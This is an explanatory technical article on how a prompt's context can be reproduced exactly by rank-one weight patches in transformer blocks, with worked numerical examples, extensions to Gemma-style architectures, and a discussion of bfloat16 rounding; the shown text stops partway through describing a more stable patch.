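# Rewriting the effect of a prompt as an equivalent low-rank weight update

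## What does it mean to rewrite a prompt as a weight update?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Changing either the prompt or the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour. Rewriting a prompt as a weight update means changing the weights so that the model produces the same output without the prompt's instructions as the original model produced with them.

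For this purpose, a prompt has two parts, a context and a query. Suppose a user gives a model an instruction to translate English into French, one worked example, and then the word "cheese". The instruction and the example are the context, and "cheese" is the query, which the model has to process in light of that context. Given only the query, an unmodified model might well continue with "cake". The rewritten model also receives only "cheese", but its altered weights make "fromage" exactly as probable as it was for the original model given the full prompt.

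Why such a trade should be possible at all becomes clear from the place where the context enters the computation.

### One token through a transformer block

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector, which in the original model was a list of 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. A textbook account by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, breaks the common version of a block into six steps. For the vector x that stands for "cheese", they run as follows:

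1. Normalisation rescales x, so that its entries have mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. Attention mixes in information from the earlier tokens. It scores each token by comparing a "query vector" computed from "cheese" with a "key" computed from that token, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax), and adds up further vectors, the "values", in those proportions.
3. The residual connection adds the original x back to the output of attention.
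4. Normalisation rescales the sum.
5. A small feedforward network, the MLP, multiplies the rescaled vector by a first weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector called a bias, sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.
6. A second residual connection adds the vector from step 3 to the output of the MLP.

(The "query vector" in step 2 is a piece of attention's machinery, and every token has one. The query, without further qualification, is the text that follows the context.)

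Attention is the only step that uses information from other tokens. The MLP applies the same weights to each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention as moving information from one token's stream of vectors into another's.

Deleting the translation instruction affects the MLP in the first block only by changing the vector it receives from attention. The MLP first multiplies that vector by W, and changing either the vector or W can change the product. Suppose W is the single number 3 and the input from attention is 4 when there is no context, so the product is 12. If adding the context raises the input to 5, the product becomes 15. Keeping the input at 4 and raising W to 3.75 also gives 15, so the rest of the MLP receives the same value either way.

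In a real transformer block, the context's shift also reaches the output through the second residual connection, which bypasses the MLP. Changing W therefore cannot account for all of the shift, and a complete patch needs another correction. From the second block onwards, the input vector already depends on the context, so the patching has to proceed block by block.

### Learning from a prompt and learning by training

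Steering a model by its context became prominent with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Its developers, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), used the term in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* to describe a model doing a task better because of instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its weights. They illustrated this with a translation prompt, which *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces. The prompt has the line "Translate English to French:", then the pair "sea otter => loutre de mer", then a new English word for the model to translate.

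Fine-tuning can instead use the same pair to change the model's weights. The trainer feeds in "sea otter", measures the probability the model gives to "loutre de mer", and computes the gradient, which shows which direction to move each weight to make that answer more probable. The trainer then moves every weight a small step in its direction, repeats this many times over many pairs, and stores the new weights. From then on, the model translates "cheese" without an instruction or example in the prompt, and the new weights apply to every later prompt, including those unrelated to French.

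The two methods also differ in how much data they use. Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, while their prompts held between 10 and 100, about as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window. With its weights unchanged, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

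It is not obvious that "learning" is the right word for this. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one it met in training. GPT-3 had certainly seen French during training. A weight update that reproduces the prompt's effect does not show which is happening, because it would reproduce the effect in both cases.

### Rank, and the LoRA form

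The weight changes are nearly always low-rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, where an outer product is a column vector times a row vector. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a rank-one matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Multiplying this matrix by an input (p, q) gives 3p + 4q times the column (1, 2). The output is therefore always a multiple of (1, 2), and it depends only on the input's component along (3, 4). An input perpendicular to (3, 4), such as (4, −3), gives zero. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can have any rank up to 1,000.

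A low-rank change takes less storage than a full one. A full change to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 1,000,000 numbers. A rank-8 change can be stored as two thin matrices, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), whose product BA is the change. Each matrix has 8,000 numbers, so together they take 16,000, or 1.6% of the full count. A rank-one change takes 2,000.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, used this saving in a fine-tuning method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a pretrained matrix W, replaces it with W + BA, and trains only B and A. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can add BA into W permanently, or store it separately as a small file called an adapter and swap it for another when the task changes. On GPT-3, adapters of rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each block cut the stored weights per task from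 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The method relies on the assumption that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change, and Hu and colleagues found a rank of one or two sufficient for GPT-3 on tasks where the full rank was 12,288.

LoRA specifies only the form of a weight change. Gradient descent is the usual way to set the values of B and A, but the form W + BA doesn't require it.

### Two ways of arriving at the weight change

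One line of work computes the weight update exactly. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for a given context and query, a rank-one update to W has the same effect on the output of a simplified block as the context itself, with an extra vector correction where there are residual connections. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the kinds of block in current use in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. The update is computed from two attention passes, one with the context and one without it, so finding it requires running the model on the full prompt, which already produces the answer. Each word the model generates also becomes the next query and needs its own update. The exact method therefore saves no computation, but it might help explain in-context learning.

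The other line of work predicts the change with a second network. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, called a network that generates another network's weights a hypernetwork. Most hypernetworks take as input a signal that describes what the target network is for, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) gives a task description as an example. For language models the output is normally a LoRA adapter, because 16,000 numbers are easier to generate than a million. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) generates the adapter from a description of a task, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates it from a document that the model should afterwards be able to answer questions about. Other groups have since applied the idea to code repositories and to the skills of AI agents, according to the overview in *vSFT* (2026).

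Generated adapters reverse the exact formula's trade-off. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*, an announcement by the company behind both systems, describes doing the heavy computation once, in training, so that each later adapter takes under a second to generate. In exchange, the user gives up exactness. No theorem guarantees that a generated adapter matches the prompt's effect, so only tests can show how closely the adapted model follows the prompted one.

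Both routes end in a low-rank matrix, but I would put little weight on that similarity by itself, because the low rank has a different cause in each case. The exact patch has rank one because it has to correct the product of W with a single vector, and one outer product is enough for that. A generated adapter has low rank because its designers chose an output of that size.

### What "equivalent" can mean

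Papers in both lines of work describe a weight change as equivalent to a context, or as a replacement for one. "Equivalent" can refer to three claims of very different strength. Below, F(W; C, x) denotes the next-token probabilities that a model with weights W computes from context C and query x, and F(W; x) denotes those it computes from the query alone.

- Equivalence for one query: for this C and this x, there is a change ΔW such that F(W + ΔW; x) = F(W; C, x). Another query may need another ΔW.
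- Equivalence for all queries: for this C, there is a single ΔW that makes the equation true whatever x is.
- Sameness of internal computation: the model with changed weights reaches its output by the same internal steps as the model with the context.

A weight update that reproduces a prompt's effect on one query may not reproduce it on another. In the earlier example, the weight was 3, the context added 1 to the input, and an input of 4 required a new weight of 3.75. With the same context, an input of 2 becomes 3 and gives a product of 9, which requires a weight of 4.5, so no single weight works for both inputs. A bias term would fix this example because the shift is always 1, but in a transformer the shift depends on the query, because attention weighs the context differently for each one. Similarly, an update that makes the model translate "cheese" as "fromage" may not work for "bread".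 Because the query appears in their formula for the update, Dherin and colleagues suggest that, for transformer blocks in general, no fixed update can represent a context exactly. This doesn't settle how well a fixed update can approximate the context's effect, and a hypernetwork needs only a good approximation.

If one fixed change did work for every query, the two models would be functionally equivalent, which *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) defines as giving the same output for every input. Networks with different weights, and even different architectures, can meet that definition. They don't have to compute the output in the same way. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) draws on an older distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly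 equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table and one who adds repeatedly are weakly equivalent up to twelve times twelve, because they get the same answers using different algorithms.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two noisy networks of four units, one in which every unit takes input from the other three and one in which the units form a chain, each copying its predecessor. With the right noise levels, the output after two updates matches the input with probability 0.578 in both networks, from every one of the 16 starting states. Yet a standard measure of how far the parts of a system work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the interconnected network and zero for the chain. The two networks no longer match after one or three updates, but the example still shows that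 a network's input–output behavior does not determine what happens inside it.

Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes would reproduce the prompted model's output, and that they picked theirs by further criteria such as minimal size. Matching the output is therefore weak evidence that a particular patch describes what the prompted model actually does. Dherin and colleagues don't claim that their update describes what actually happens in the forward pass. They call the update implicit because the hardware never performs it, and they distinguish their approach from work that traces the model's actual circuits. When the prompted model processes "cheese", attention fetches information from the French example, whereas the patched model has no example to fetch from and already holds that information in W.

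Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Algebra, with a numerical check, can establish equivalence for one query. A claim about all queries has to be tested on queries that weren't used to make the weight change. Showing that both models do the same computation requires looking inside them, for instance to see whether disabling a component that ruins one also ruins the other. Comparing the weight changes is a start. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that adapters from hypernetworks have a sharply different geometry from adapters made by ordinary fine-tuning. But different weights can compute the same function, so a difference in geometry does not by itself prove a difference in computation.

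## How does a context become a rank-one change to MLP weights?

Dherin and colleagues published a proof of equivalence for a single query in July 2025 and strengthened it in a June 2026 version. The proof takes only a few lines of linear algebra.

### The equation a patch has to satisfy

A simplified block has attention followed by an MLP, with no normalisation or residual connections. Attention turns the query into a vector a when the query stands alone, and into a different vector a_C when the context comes before it. The difference d = a_C − a, called the context vector, holds everything the context contributes to this block at the query's position.

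The MLP multiplies its input by W, adds a bias b, and sends the sum through its remaining steps. Call these remaining steps f. The block's output is then f(Wa_C + b) with the context and f(Wa + b) without it. A patch is a matrix M added to W. For f to receive the same input once the context is gone, M has to satisfy

(W + M)a = Wa_C.

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

Ma = Wd.

Any M that satisfies this equation reproduces the block's output exactly, whatever f is. The equation is slightly stricter than necessary, because f can give the same output for two different inputs (for instance, when it sets negative entries to zero).

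The theorem doesn't depend on how attention works either, so Dherin and colleagues state it for any "contextual layer", meaning a layer that can process a query alone or together with a context. They also tested it with a recurrent network in place of attention. Unlike attention, a recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and carries a running summary forward. The patched model still matched the original.

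The theorem also covers removing only part of a context. In that case, a is the attention output with the remaining text, and the patch replaces only the deleted text. In the translation prompt, a patch could replace the worked example while the instruction stays.

### The smallest solution

The equation Ma = Wd leaves M largely undetermined. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the equation puts 1,000 conditions on 1,000,000 unknown entries. Dherin and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their first version gave the formula and verified it by substitution, and the 2026 version adds a proof that no smaller patch exists. Provided that a is not zero, the smallest patch is

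M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and |a|² is its squared length.

The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising a quantity subject to constraints. The quantity here is ½|M|², half the squared Frobenius norm, which has the same minimum as the norm itself and a tidier derivative. There is one constraint for each row of W, so the multipliers form a column vector λ with one entry per row:

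L(M, λ) = ½|M|² − λᵀ(Ma − Wd).

1. The derivative of L with respect to the entry of M in row i and column j is M_ij − λ_i a_j. At the minimum this is zero for every i and j, so M = λaᵀ. M is therefore a column times a row, before the constraint has even come in.
2. Putting M = λaᵀ into the constraint gives λ(aᵀa) = Wd, so λ = Wd / |a|².
3. Putting this λ back into M = λaᵀ gives the formula.

To confirm that this is a minimum, let M + N be any other solution. Both M and M + N send a to Wd, so Na = 0. The squared norm of M + N is |M|² + |N|² plus twice the sum of the products of matching entries of M and N. That sum equals λᵀNa, which is zero. So |M + N|² = |M|² + |N|², and every other solution has a larger norm than M.

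We can also see geometrically why the rank is one. The equation fixes the dot product of each row of M with a. The shortest vector that has a given dot product with a points along a, so every row of the smallest patch is a multiple of aᵀ.

The formula also determines what the patch does to other inputs. For any vector u that reaches the MLP,

Mu = (aᵀu / |a|²) Wd.

The fraction is one if u equals a, so the patch adds the full correction Wd, and zero if u is orthogonal to a, so (W + M)u = Wu. Other inputs get some multiple of Wd, whether or not the context would have affected them in that way, so a patch for one query may fail on another.

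The size of the patch is |Wd| / |a|, so it grows with the context's effect on the product and shrinks as a gets longer. When a is zero, generally no patch exists, because every matrix sends the zero vector to zero.

Adding Wd to the bias b instead would give f the correct input even when a is zero. But it would also shift the MLP's first product by Wd for every input, including those orthogonal to a. Goldwaser and colleagues prefer matrix patches because they change the output only for inputs with a component in a particular direction. The rank-one matrix is therefore a reasonable choice, but not the only way to absorb the context.

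Since the 1960s, numerical analysts have used the same minimal rank-one correction to make an estimated matrix match a new measurement of its effect on one vector. Dherin and colleagues recognised that removing a context from a transformer block is the same kind of problem.

### A worked example

Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Suppose attention outputs a = (3, 4) for the query alone and a_C = (4, 2) for the query with its context. The patch then follows in four steps:

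1. The context vector is d = (4, 2) − (3, 4) = (1, −2).
2. Multiplying by W gives Wd = (1 − 4, −2) = (−3, −2).
3. The squared length of a is 9 + 16 = 25.
4. The patch M is the column (−3, −2) times the row (3, 4), divided by 25. Its rows are (−9, −12)/25 and (−6, −8)/25.

With the context, the original matrix gives Wa_C = (4 + 4, 2) = (8, 2). Without the context, it gives Wa = (3 + 8, 4) = (11, 4). Adding the patch's output, Ma = (−75/25, −50/25) = (−3, −2), changes this to (8, 2), so the rest of the MLP receives the same vector as it does with the context.

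Other patches also turn (11, 4) into (8, 2). The table compares the minimal one with two alternatives, and its last column lists what each adds to the output for (4, −3), an input orthogonal to a.

| Rows of the patch | Rank | Frobenius norm | Added for input (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.36, −0.48) and (−0.24, −0.32) | 1 | 0.72 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) and (−0.67, 0) | 1 | 1.20 | (−4, −2.67) |
| (−1, 0) and (0, −0.5) | 2 | 1.12 | (−4, 1.5) |

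All three patches add (−3, −2) for the input (3, 4), up to rounding. Two of them have rank one, so the rank doesn't determine the patch. Requiring minimal size leaves only one patch and also guarantees that inputs orthogonal to (3, 4) keep their original outputs.

### The residual connection needs a second patch

In a real transformer block, the vector that enters the MLP also travels around it and joins the MLP's output at the end. Dherin and colleagues write the output of such a block, with the context present, as

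a_C + W′g(Wa_C + b) + b′,

where g is the MLP's middle step, W′ is its second weight matrix and b′ is its output bias. In this version a and a_C include the query's own vector x, which the first residual connection adds to the output of attention. Because x is the same with and without the context, it cancels in the subtraction, and d is still just the change in attention's output.

Removing the context changes a_C to a in two places. The matrix patch M corrects the one inside the MLP. Outside the MLP, the bypass now carries a, which differs from a_C by exactly d. Adding d to the output bias b′ makes up the difference:

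a + W′g((W + M)a + b) + b′ + d = a_C + W′g(Wa_C + b) + b′.

To continue the example, suppose both biases are zero, W′ leaves its input unchanged, and g only sets negative entries to zero. With the context, the original block outputs (4, 2) + (8, 2) = (12, 4). Without the context, and with only W patched, it outputs (3, 4) + (8, 2) = (11, 6). Adding d = (1, −2) restores (12, 4).

Dherin and colleagues point out that this second patch amounts to adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, just as researchers add a "steering vector" to change a model's behaviour. Many current models have no output bias, so their correction has to go into other weights.

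### From one block to a stack

A language model has many blocks, and the context enters through the attention layer of each one. The patches have to go in one block at a time, from the first to the last, and the proof is by induction.

When the model runs with the full context, the query's vector is x₀ before the first block and x₁, x₂ and so on after each successive block. The patched model, which runs without the context, starts from the same x₀ because a token's embedding does not depend on its neighbours. The single-block theorem gives a matrix patch and a bias patch that make the first block output x₁ without the context. The second block then receives x₁ in both models, so the theorem also gives patches that make it output x₂. The same step works at every later block, provided that the vector entering each MLP is non-zero. After the last block, both models have the same vector for the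 query and therefore the same next-token probabilities.

The patches for later blocks have to be computed from x₁, x₂ and so on. Running the original model on the query alone would give the wrong vectors, because they would lack the context's effect on earlier blocks. In the patched model, the query reaches the second block as x₁, which already contains the context's effect on the first block. Goldwaser and colleagues also note, about their multi-layer proof, that the patched model's intermediate vectors differ from those of an ordinary context-free run.

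In the example, suppose that a plain run sends (3, 4) into the second block's MLP and M is the patch computed for that input. If patching the first block changes the incoming vector to (5, 0), M adds (−1.8, −1.2) to the product, only 60% of the (−3, −2) it was built to add. The correction that (5, 0) requires may also be far from (−3, −2), because it depends on the difference between (5, 0) and the with-context vector.

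The model first has to run on the full prompt, because the with-context attention output at each block depends on the context tokens' vectors at that depth, and only a full run produces those. Goldwaser and colleagues' algorithm records the query's vector after every block in this run. It then goes through the blocks again without the context and computes each patch so that the block's output matches the recorded vector. Each block's input is the actual output of the patched block before it, including any rounding error, so the next patch corrects that error and stops it from building up.

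When a user sends a prompt, an ordinary run computes a_C at each block but not a, so the context vector d does not appear as a separate quantity in that pass. If the patched run removes the whole context, attention has only the query's own token to draw on. The softmax of a single score is always one, so attention reduces to a fixed linear operation on that token's vector. The patched model therefore reaches the same output as the ordinary run without exchanging information between tokens.

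### The test on a ten-layer transformer

Dherin and colleagues tested the stacked version on linear regression. For each prompt, they drew a random vector w of two numbers. The context consisted of 100 examples, each a random point and its dot product with w. The query was a new point with a zero in place of its dot product, which the model had to predict. Because w changes with every prompt, training cannot store it in the weights, and the model has to get it from the context. Without the examples, the best guess is always zero.

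They trained a transformer from scratch on this task, with ten blocks and eight attention heads per block. Then they removed all 100 examples, patched every block, and ran the model on the query alone. Over 100 new tasks, the difference between the original and patched outputs had an average length of at most about 10⁻⁶ after each block. In a simpler model with one block and no normalisation, the predictions agreed to about 10⁻⁷. Rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic typically produces errors of this size.

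The losses of the two versions also matched at every checkpoint during training. This is expected because the algebraic identity doesn't depend on what the weights have learned, so it holds for a barely trained model as well as for one that solves the regression task well. The experiment therefore confirms that the formulas and the code are right, but it is not evidence that the model has learned to solve the task by updating weights.

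This model includes layer normalisation, which the derivation so far has left out. Dherin and colleagues' appendix labels the design "Pre-LN", meaning normalisation before attention and before the MLP, but its formula normalises after each residual addition, as the original 2017 transformer did. The derivation extends easily to this arrangement. The normalisation after attention counts as part of the contextual layer, so a and a_C are the normalised vectors. The normalisation at the end of the block acts on a sum that the patches have already made equal in the two models.

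### Normalisation before the MLP, and other positions

Most current language models normalise before the MLP, and the vector that travels around the MLP skips this step. The MLP and the bypass therefore carry different vectors, and a single difference d no longer serves for both patches. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to this case. Write n and n_C for the normalised versions of a and a_C. The matrix patch uses the normalised vectors,

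M = W(n_C − n)nᵀ / |n|²,

while the output bias still changes by d = a_C − a.

In the example, layer normalisation (without its optional learned scale and offset) turns a = (3, 4) into n = (−1, 1) and a_C = (4, 2) into n_C = (1, −1). Then W(n_C − n) = (−2, −2) and |n|² = 2, so both rows of M are (1, −1). The patched matrix maps n to (−1, −1), the same output that the original matrix gives for n_C. The bias patch is (1, −2), as before.

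Now n must be non-zero, rather than a. Without a learned scale and offset, n is zero only if all the entries of a are equal. Otherwise, the squared length of n is essentially its number of entries, so the patch no longer becomes very large just because a is short.

Innocenti and Achour also extended the theorem from the last position in the prompt to every position by substituting the vector at position i for the query's with-context vector in the formula. The patched block still receives only the query, but it now outputs what the original block gave for token i. In the translation prompt, a patched block that receives only "cheese" would output the vector for "mer" in the worked example. The patch then has to account for the difference between the two tokens as well as for the context.

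It is odd to call this an effect of the context on "cheese", but the theorem still applies because the algebra works for any target vector. A patch exists whether or not the query has any special relation to the text before it.

For their main test, Innocenti and Achour trained a transformer with five blocks and three attention heads per block on the same kind of regression task, with 50 examples in each context. At several points in training, they computed the mean squared difference between the patched and original outputs of every block, averaged over 128 prompts and all 51 positions. They report an excellent match, consistent across random seeds. Each block starts from its query vector in the full-context run, so errors cannot build up from block to block as they could in Dherin and colleagues' ten-layer test.

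A further test added pre-layer normalisation. The researchers had trouble getting this model to perform well on new regression problems, even after trying many training settings, but the theorem doesn't depend on how well the model performs. Both tests cover a single prediction step, and Innocenti and Achour say that answers of several tokens still need to be studied.

They also compared the directions of the patches, using a score that is one when two matrices point the same way and zero when they are orthogonal. Within a block, the patches for different positions formed a pattern of similarities that looked much the same from block to block. The model in this comparison had no layer normalisation, so these patches all share the row aᵀ, the query-only input to the MLP, and their similarity depends only on their columns. The patches for the last token showed no pattern of similarity between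 blocks at any stage of training. This is weak evidence that the blocks absorb the context in different ways. The rows of W correspond to the MLP's hidden units, whose order is arbitrary in each block, so two blocks could respond to the context in much the same way and still have patches that look unrelated.

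## Does the result hold in the language models in use?

The original theorem relies on the MLP having an output bias, which many current language models lack, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. The theorem adds the context vector d to this bias to make up for the share of the context's effect that bypasses the MLP. Leaving biases out seems to do little harm. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that it made the Falcon models no worse at predicting text or at tasks given without examples. Innocenti and Achour's extension to pre-layer normalisation still puts d in the output bias, so it doesn't cover models without one either.

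Gemma and Llama also use different kinds of MLP and normalisation. Their MLPs are gated, so two matrices multiply the input instead of one. Their normalisation is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Llama normalises only the input to each attention layer and MLP. Gemma also normalises the output, as *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the newest models still do.

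Goldwaser and colleagues found patches that work for these designs.

### The patches for a Gemma block

Let a again be the vector that leaves attention, with the query's own vector already added. The second half of a Gemma block processes it in five steps:

1. RMSNorm turns a into n.
2. The matrices W_gate and W_up each multiply n. A smooth function called GELU acts on every entry of the first product, and the result multiplies the second product entry by entry.
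3. A third matrix, W_down, multiplies the outcome.
4. A second RMSNorm divides this vector by its root mean square, which gives h, and multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of a learned scale vector s.
5. The residual connection adds a.

The block's output is a + s ⊙ h, where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. With the context present, it is a_C + s ⊙ h_C.

Goldwaser and colleagues first correct the input to the MLP. The formula is the familiar one, applied to both matrices:

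ΔW_gate = W_gate(n_C − n)nᵀ / |n|²

ΔW_up = W_up(n_C − n)nᵀ / |n|²

Both products in step 2 now equal their with-context values, so steps 2 and 3 run as they would with the context, and step 4 produces h_C. The only remaining error is in step 5, where the residual connection adds a instead of a_C. The last weights before that addition are the entries of s, so the second correction goes there:

Δs = d ÷ h_C,

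with the division done entry by entry. The patched block then outputs a + (s + Δs) ⊙ h_C = a + s ⊙ h_C + d, which equals a_C + s ⊙ h_C.

In the earlier example, a = (3, 4) and a_C = (4, 2), so d = (1, −2). Let s be (1, 1) and h_C be (1.4, 0.2), which has a root mean square of one. With the context, the block outputs (4, 2) + (1.4, 0.2) = (5.4, 2.2). The scale has to change by (1/1.4, −2/0.2), or about (0.71, −10), which makes it about (1.71, −9). Without the context, the patched block outputs (3 + 2.4, 4 − 1.8) = (5.4, 2.2), the same as the original block with the context.

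The second entry of the scale went from 1 to −9 because the matching entry of h_C was small. If that entry were zero, no scale could produce the missing −2, so the theorem requires every entry of h_C to be non-zero. This condition is mild in exact arithmetic, but small entries are the method's main weakness on real hardware.

### Controllability

The Gemma proof corrects the input and then the output, and each correction depends on only one property of the block. Goldwaser and colleagues define the two properties separately:

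- A function is input-controllable if a change to its weights can imitate any change to its input. The weight change may depend on both the old input and the new one.
- A function is output-controllable if, for any fixed input, a change to its weights can add any chosen vector to its output.

The general theorem covers any block that adds the output of an MLP to a vector that bypasses it. It treats the MLP as an inner function followed by an outer function. If the inner function is input-controllable and the outer function is output-controllable, an exact patch exists for every context and query. The proof makes the same two corrections as before, changing the inner weights to restore the with-context value inside the MLP and the outer weights to add d.

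Any MLP that starts by multiplying its input by one or more matrices has input control, provided that the input isn't zero, because each matrix can take its own rank-one patch. Output control depends on how the MLP ends, which differs between architectures.

| How the MLP ends | Example | Change that adds d to the output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | GPT-2 | Add d to the bias | None |
| Weight matrix W′, with input y | Llama | Add dyᵀ / \|y\|² to W′ | y is not zero |
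| Scale vector s, applied to h | Gemma | Add d ÷ h to s | No entry of h is zero |
| Weighted sum of several MLPs ("experts") | Mixtral | Make each active expert add d/G, where G is the sum of their weights | G is not zero, and each expert is output-controllable |
| Any of these endings, with attention and MLP in parallel | GPT-J | Make the MLP add d; its input needs no patch | The ending is output-controllable |

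In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router chooses a few MLPs for each token and weights their outputs. If it gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.3, their sum G is 0.9, so each expert has to add d/0.9 to its output for the weighted sum to increase by d. The router uses the same input as the experts, so removing the context could also change which experts it picks. If the router begins with a matrix multiplication, applying the same rank-one patch as for W_gate keeps its choices unchanged.

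A parallel block feeds the same vector to attention and the MLP, and adds both outputs to the residual stream (the vector passed from block to block). The context therefore doesn't affect the MLP within that block, so the MLP's output weights have to reproduce the whole change that the context makes to attention's output. Falcon combines this layout with bias-free layers, so it needs only one rank-one patch per block, on the MLP's output matrix.

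These cases cover most common open models, including Mistral and Qwen, but not every recent design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose residual stream is several times wider than each layer's input, with learned matrices that mix the stream's parts between blocks. An MLP that produces one vector of ordinary length probably can't correct every part of such a stream independently, so matching the original model block by block would also require changing other weights.

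### Why the scale has to be adjustable

Goldwaser and colleagues also prove that the patch can fail if a block ends in RMSNorm and its scale s can't change. RMSNorm fixes the length of h at √D, where D is the number of entries. The length of s ⊙ h is therefore at most √D times the largest absolute entry of s, and two such outputs can differ by at most twice that. Attention's shift d has no such limit, because other weights determine its size. If d is longer than the maximum difference between two outputs, no change to W_gate, W_up or W_down can make up for it.

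The numerical example fails even though its d has length 2.24, which is within the proof's limit of 2√2, or about 2.83. The MLP's branch must output s ⊙ h_C + d = (1.4, 0.2) + (1, −2) = (2.4, −1.8), a vector of length 3. With the scale fixed at (1, 1), every possible output has length √2, or about 1.41. So the proof's condition is sufficient for failure but not necessary. A fixed scale confines the outputs to a surface, and even a small shift will usually move the required output off that surface.

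Gemma's scales are ordinary trained weights, so the positive theorem applies to Gemma. But a patch confined to the MLP's matrices, such as a LoRA adapter on them, generally can't reproduce a Gemma block's output exactly.

### Patching a whole model, token by token

The induction from one block to many works as it did for the original theorem. Goldwaser and colleagues compute the patches one block at a time to match a recorded run on the full prompt. To generate text, they repeat this for every token. The original model receives the prompt and all the text generated so far, while the patched model receives only the latest token. They then choose the next token from the patched model's probabilities, discard the patches, and start again with the longer text.

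The patches therefore include the effect of the model's own earlier words as well as that of the prompt. Because each patch applies to only one token, *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) calls them impractical for storage and looks for a fixed replacement.

The main tests used the 1-billion-weight and 4-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 that were trained to follow instructions. One prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. Four others included requests for a haiku about three siblings and an explanation of a computer bug for a medieval peasant. One asked for twenty words on the meaning of life without the letter "e". The original model failed to follow that instruction, and a faithful patch has to reproduce such failures too.

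At each step, the researchers compared the two models' most probable tokens and their full sets of logits (the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities). After a mismatch, they recorded the error and had the patched model continue from the original model's text. The agreement rates below therefore describe single steps in which both models continue the same generated text. A patched model that continued from its own output could diverge much further after one wrong token.

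In 32-bit precision (float32), the patched model chose the same token as the original model every time and produced almost the same logits. With a simple patch in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in practice, token agreement fell to 87.5%. A more stable form of the patch raised it to 98%.

The researchers also tested a prompt containing an image. They used the 4-billion-weight model because the smaller one has no vision encoder, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The patches worked again, as the theorem predicts. An image reaches the transformer blocks as a series of vectors, like text, and the proof doesn't depend on where those vectors came from.

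### Small divisors and rounding

The 87.5% figure comes from rounding in the arithmetic, since the identity is exact. Bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, compared with about seven for float32. The patched model recomputes h_C with patched and rounded matrices, so it gets a slightly different vector. If the second entry in the example came out as 0.21 instead of 0.20, the original scale of 1 would leave the error at 0.01, but the patched scale of −9 would turn it into −0.09. If the entry were 0.002 instead of 0.2, the scale would have to be about −1,000. A Gemma vector has many entries, so some are likely to be very small.

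The other patches divide by the squared length of a whole vector, which is tiny only if every entry is tiny. Falcon 7B is a useful comparison because its blocks have no scale vector after the MLP. Goldwaser and colleagues found that its patched version matched every token in bfloat16 with no special treatment. This is what one would expect if small divisors were the cause, though Falcon differs from Gemma in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

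Some disagreement is normal in 16-bit arithmetic even without a patch. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran unmodified models in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16, always taking the most probable token. Between 49% and 100% of the answers differed between the formats, depending on the model and the task. Most of the differences began where the two most probable tokens were almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similar differences between runs on different hardware, and almost no variation in float32.

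These percentages aren't directly comparable with 87.5% because they count whole answers, in which one changed token can alter everything that follows. The share of steps with a near-tie is a closer comparison. In Du and colleagues' tests, the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other in only about 1% of steps, whereas Gemma's simple patch changed the chosen token in 12.5% of steps. The models and prompts were different, but the gap between 1% and 12.5% suggests that the patch itself caused most of the errors.

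The stable patch lets W_down do most of the work. In the example, the MLP's branch has to supply g = (2.4, −1.8). The simple patch leaves h_C at (1.4, 0.2) and stretches each entry separately to reach g. The stable patch works in three steps:

1. Find the vector h* with a root mean square of one for which s ⊙ h* comes closest to g. With s = (1, 1), this vector points in the same direction as g, so h* = (1.13, −0.85).
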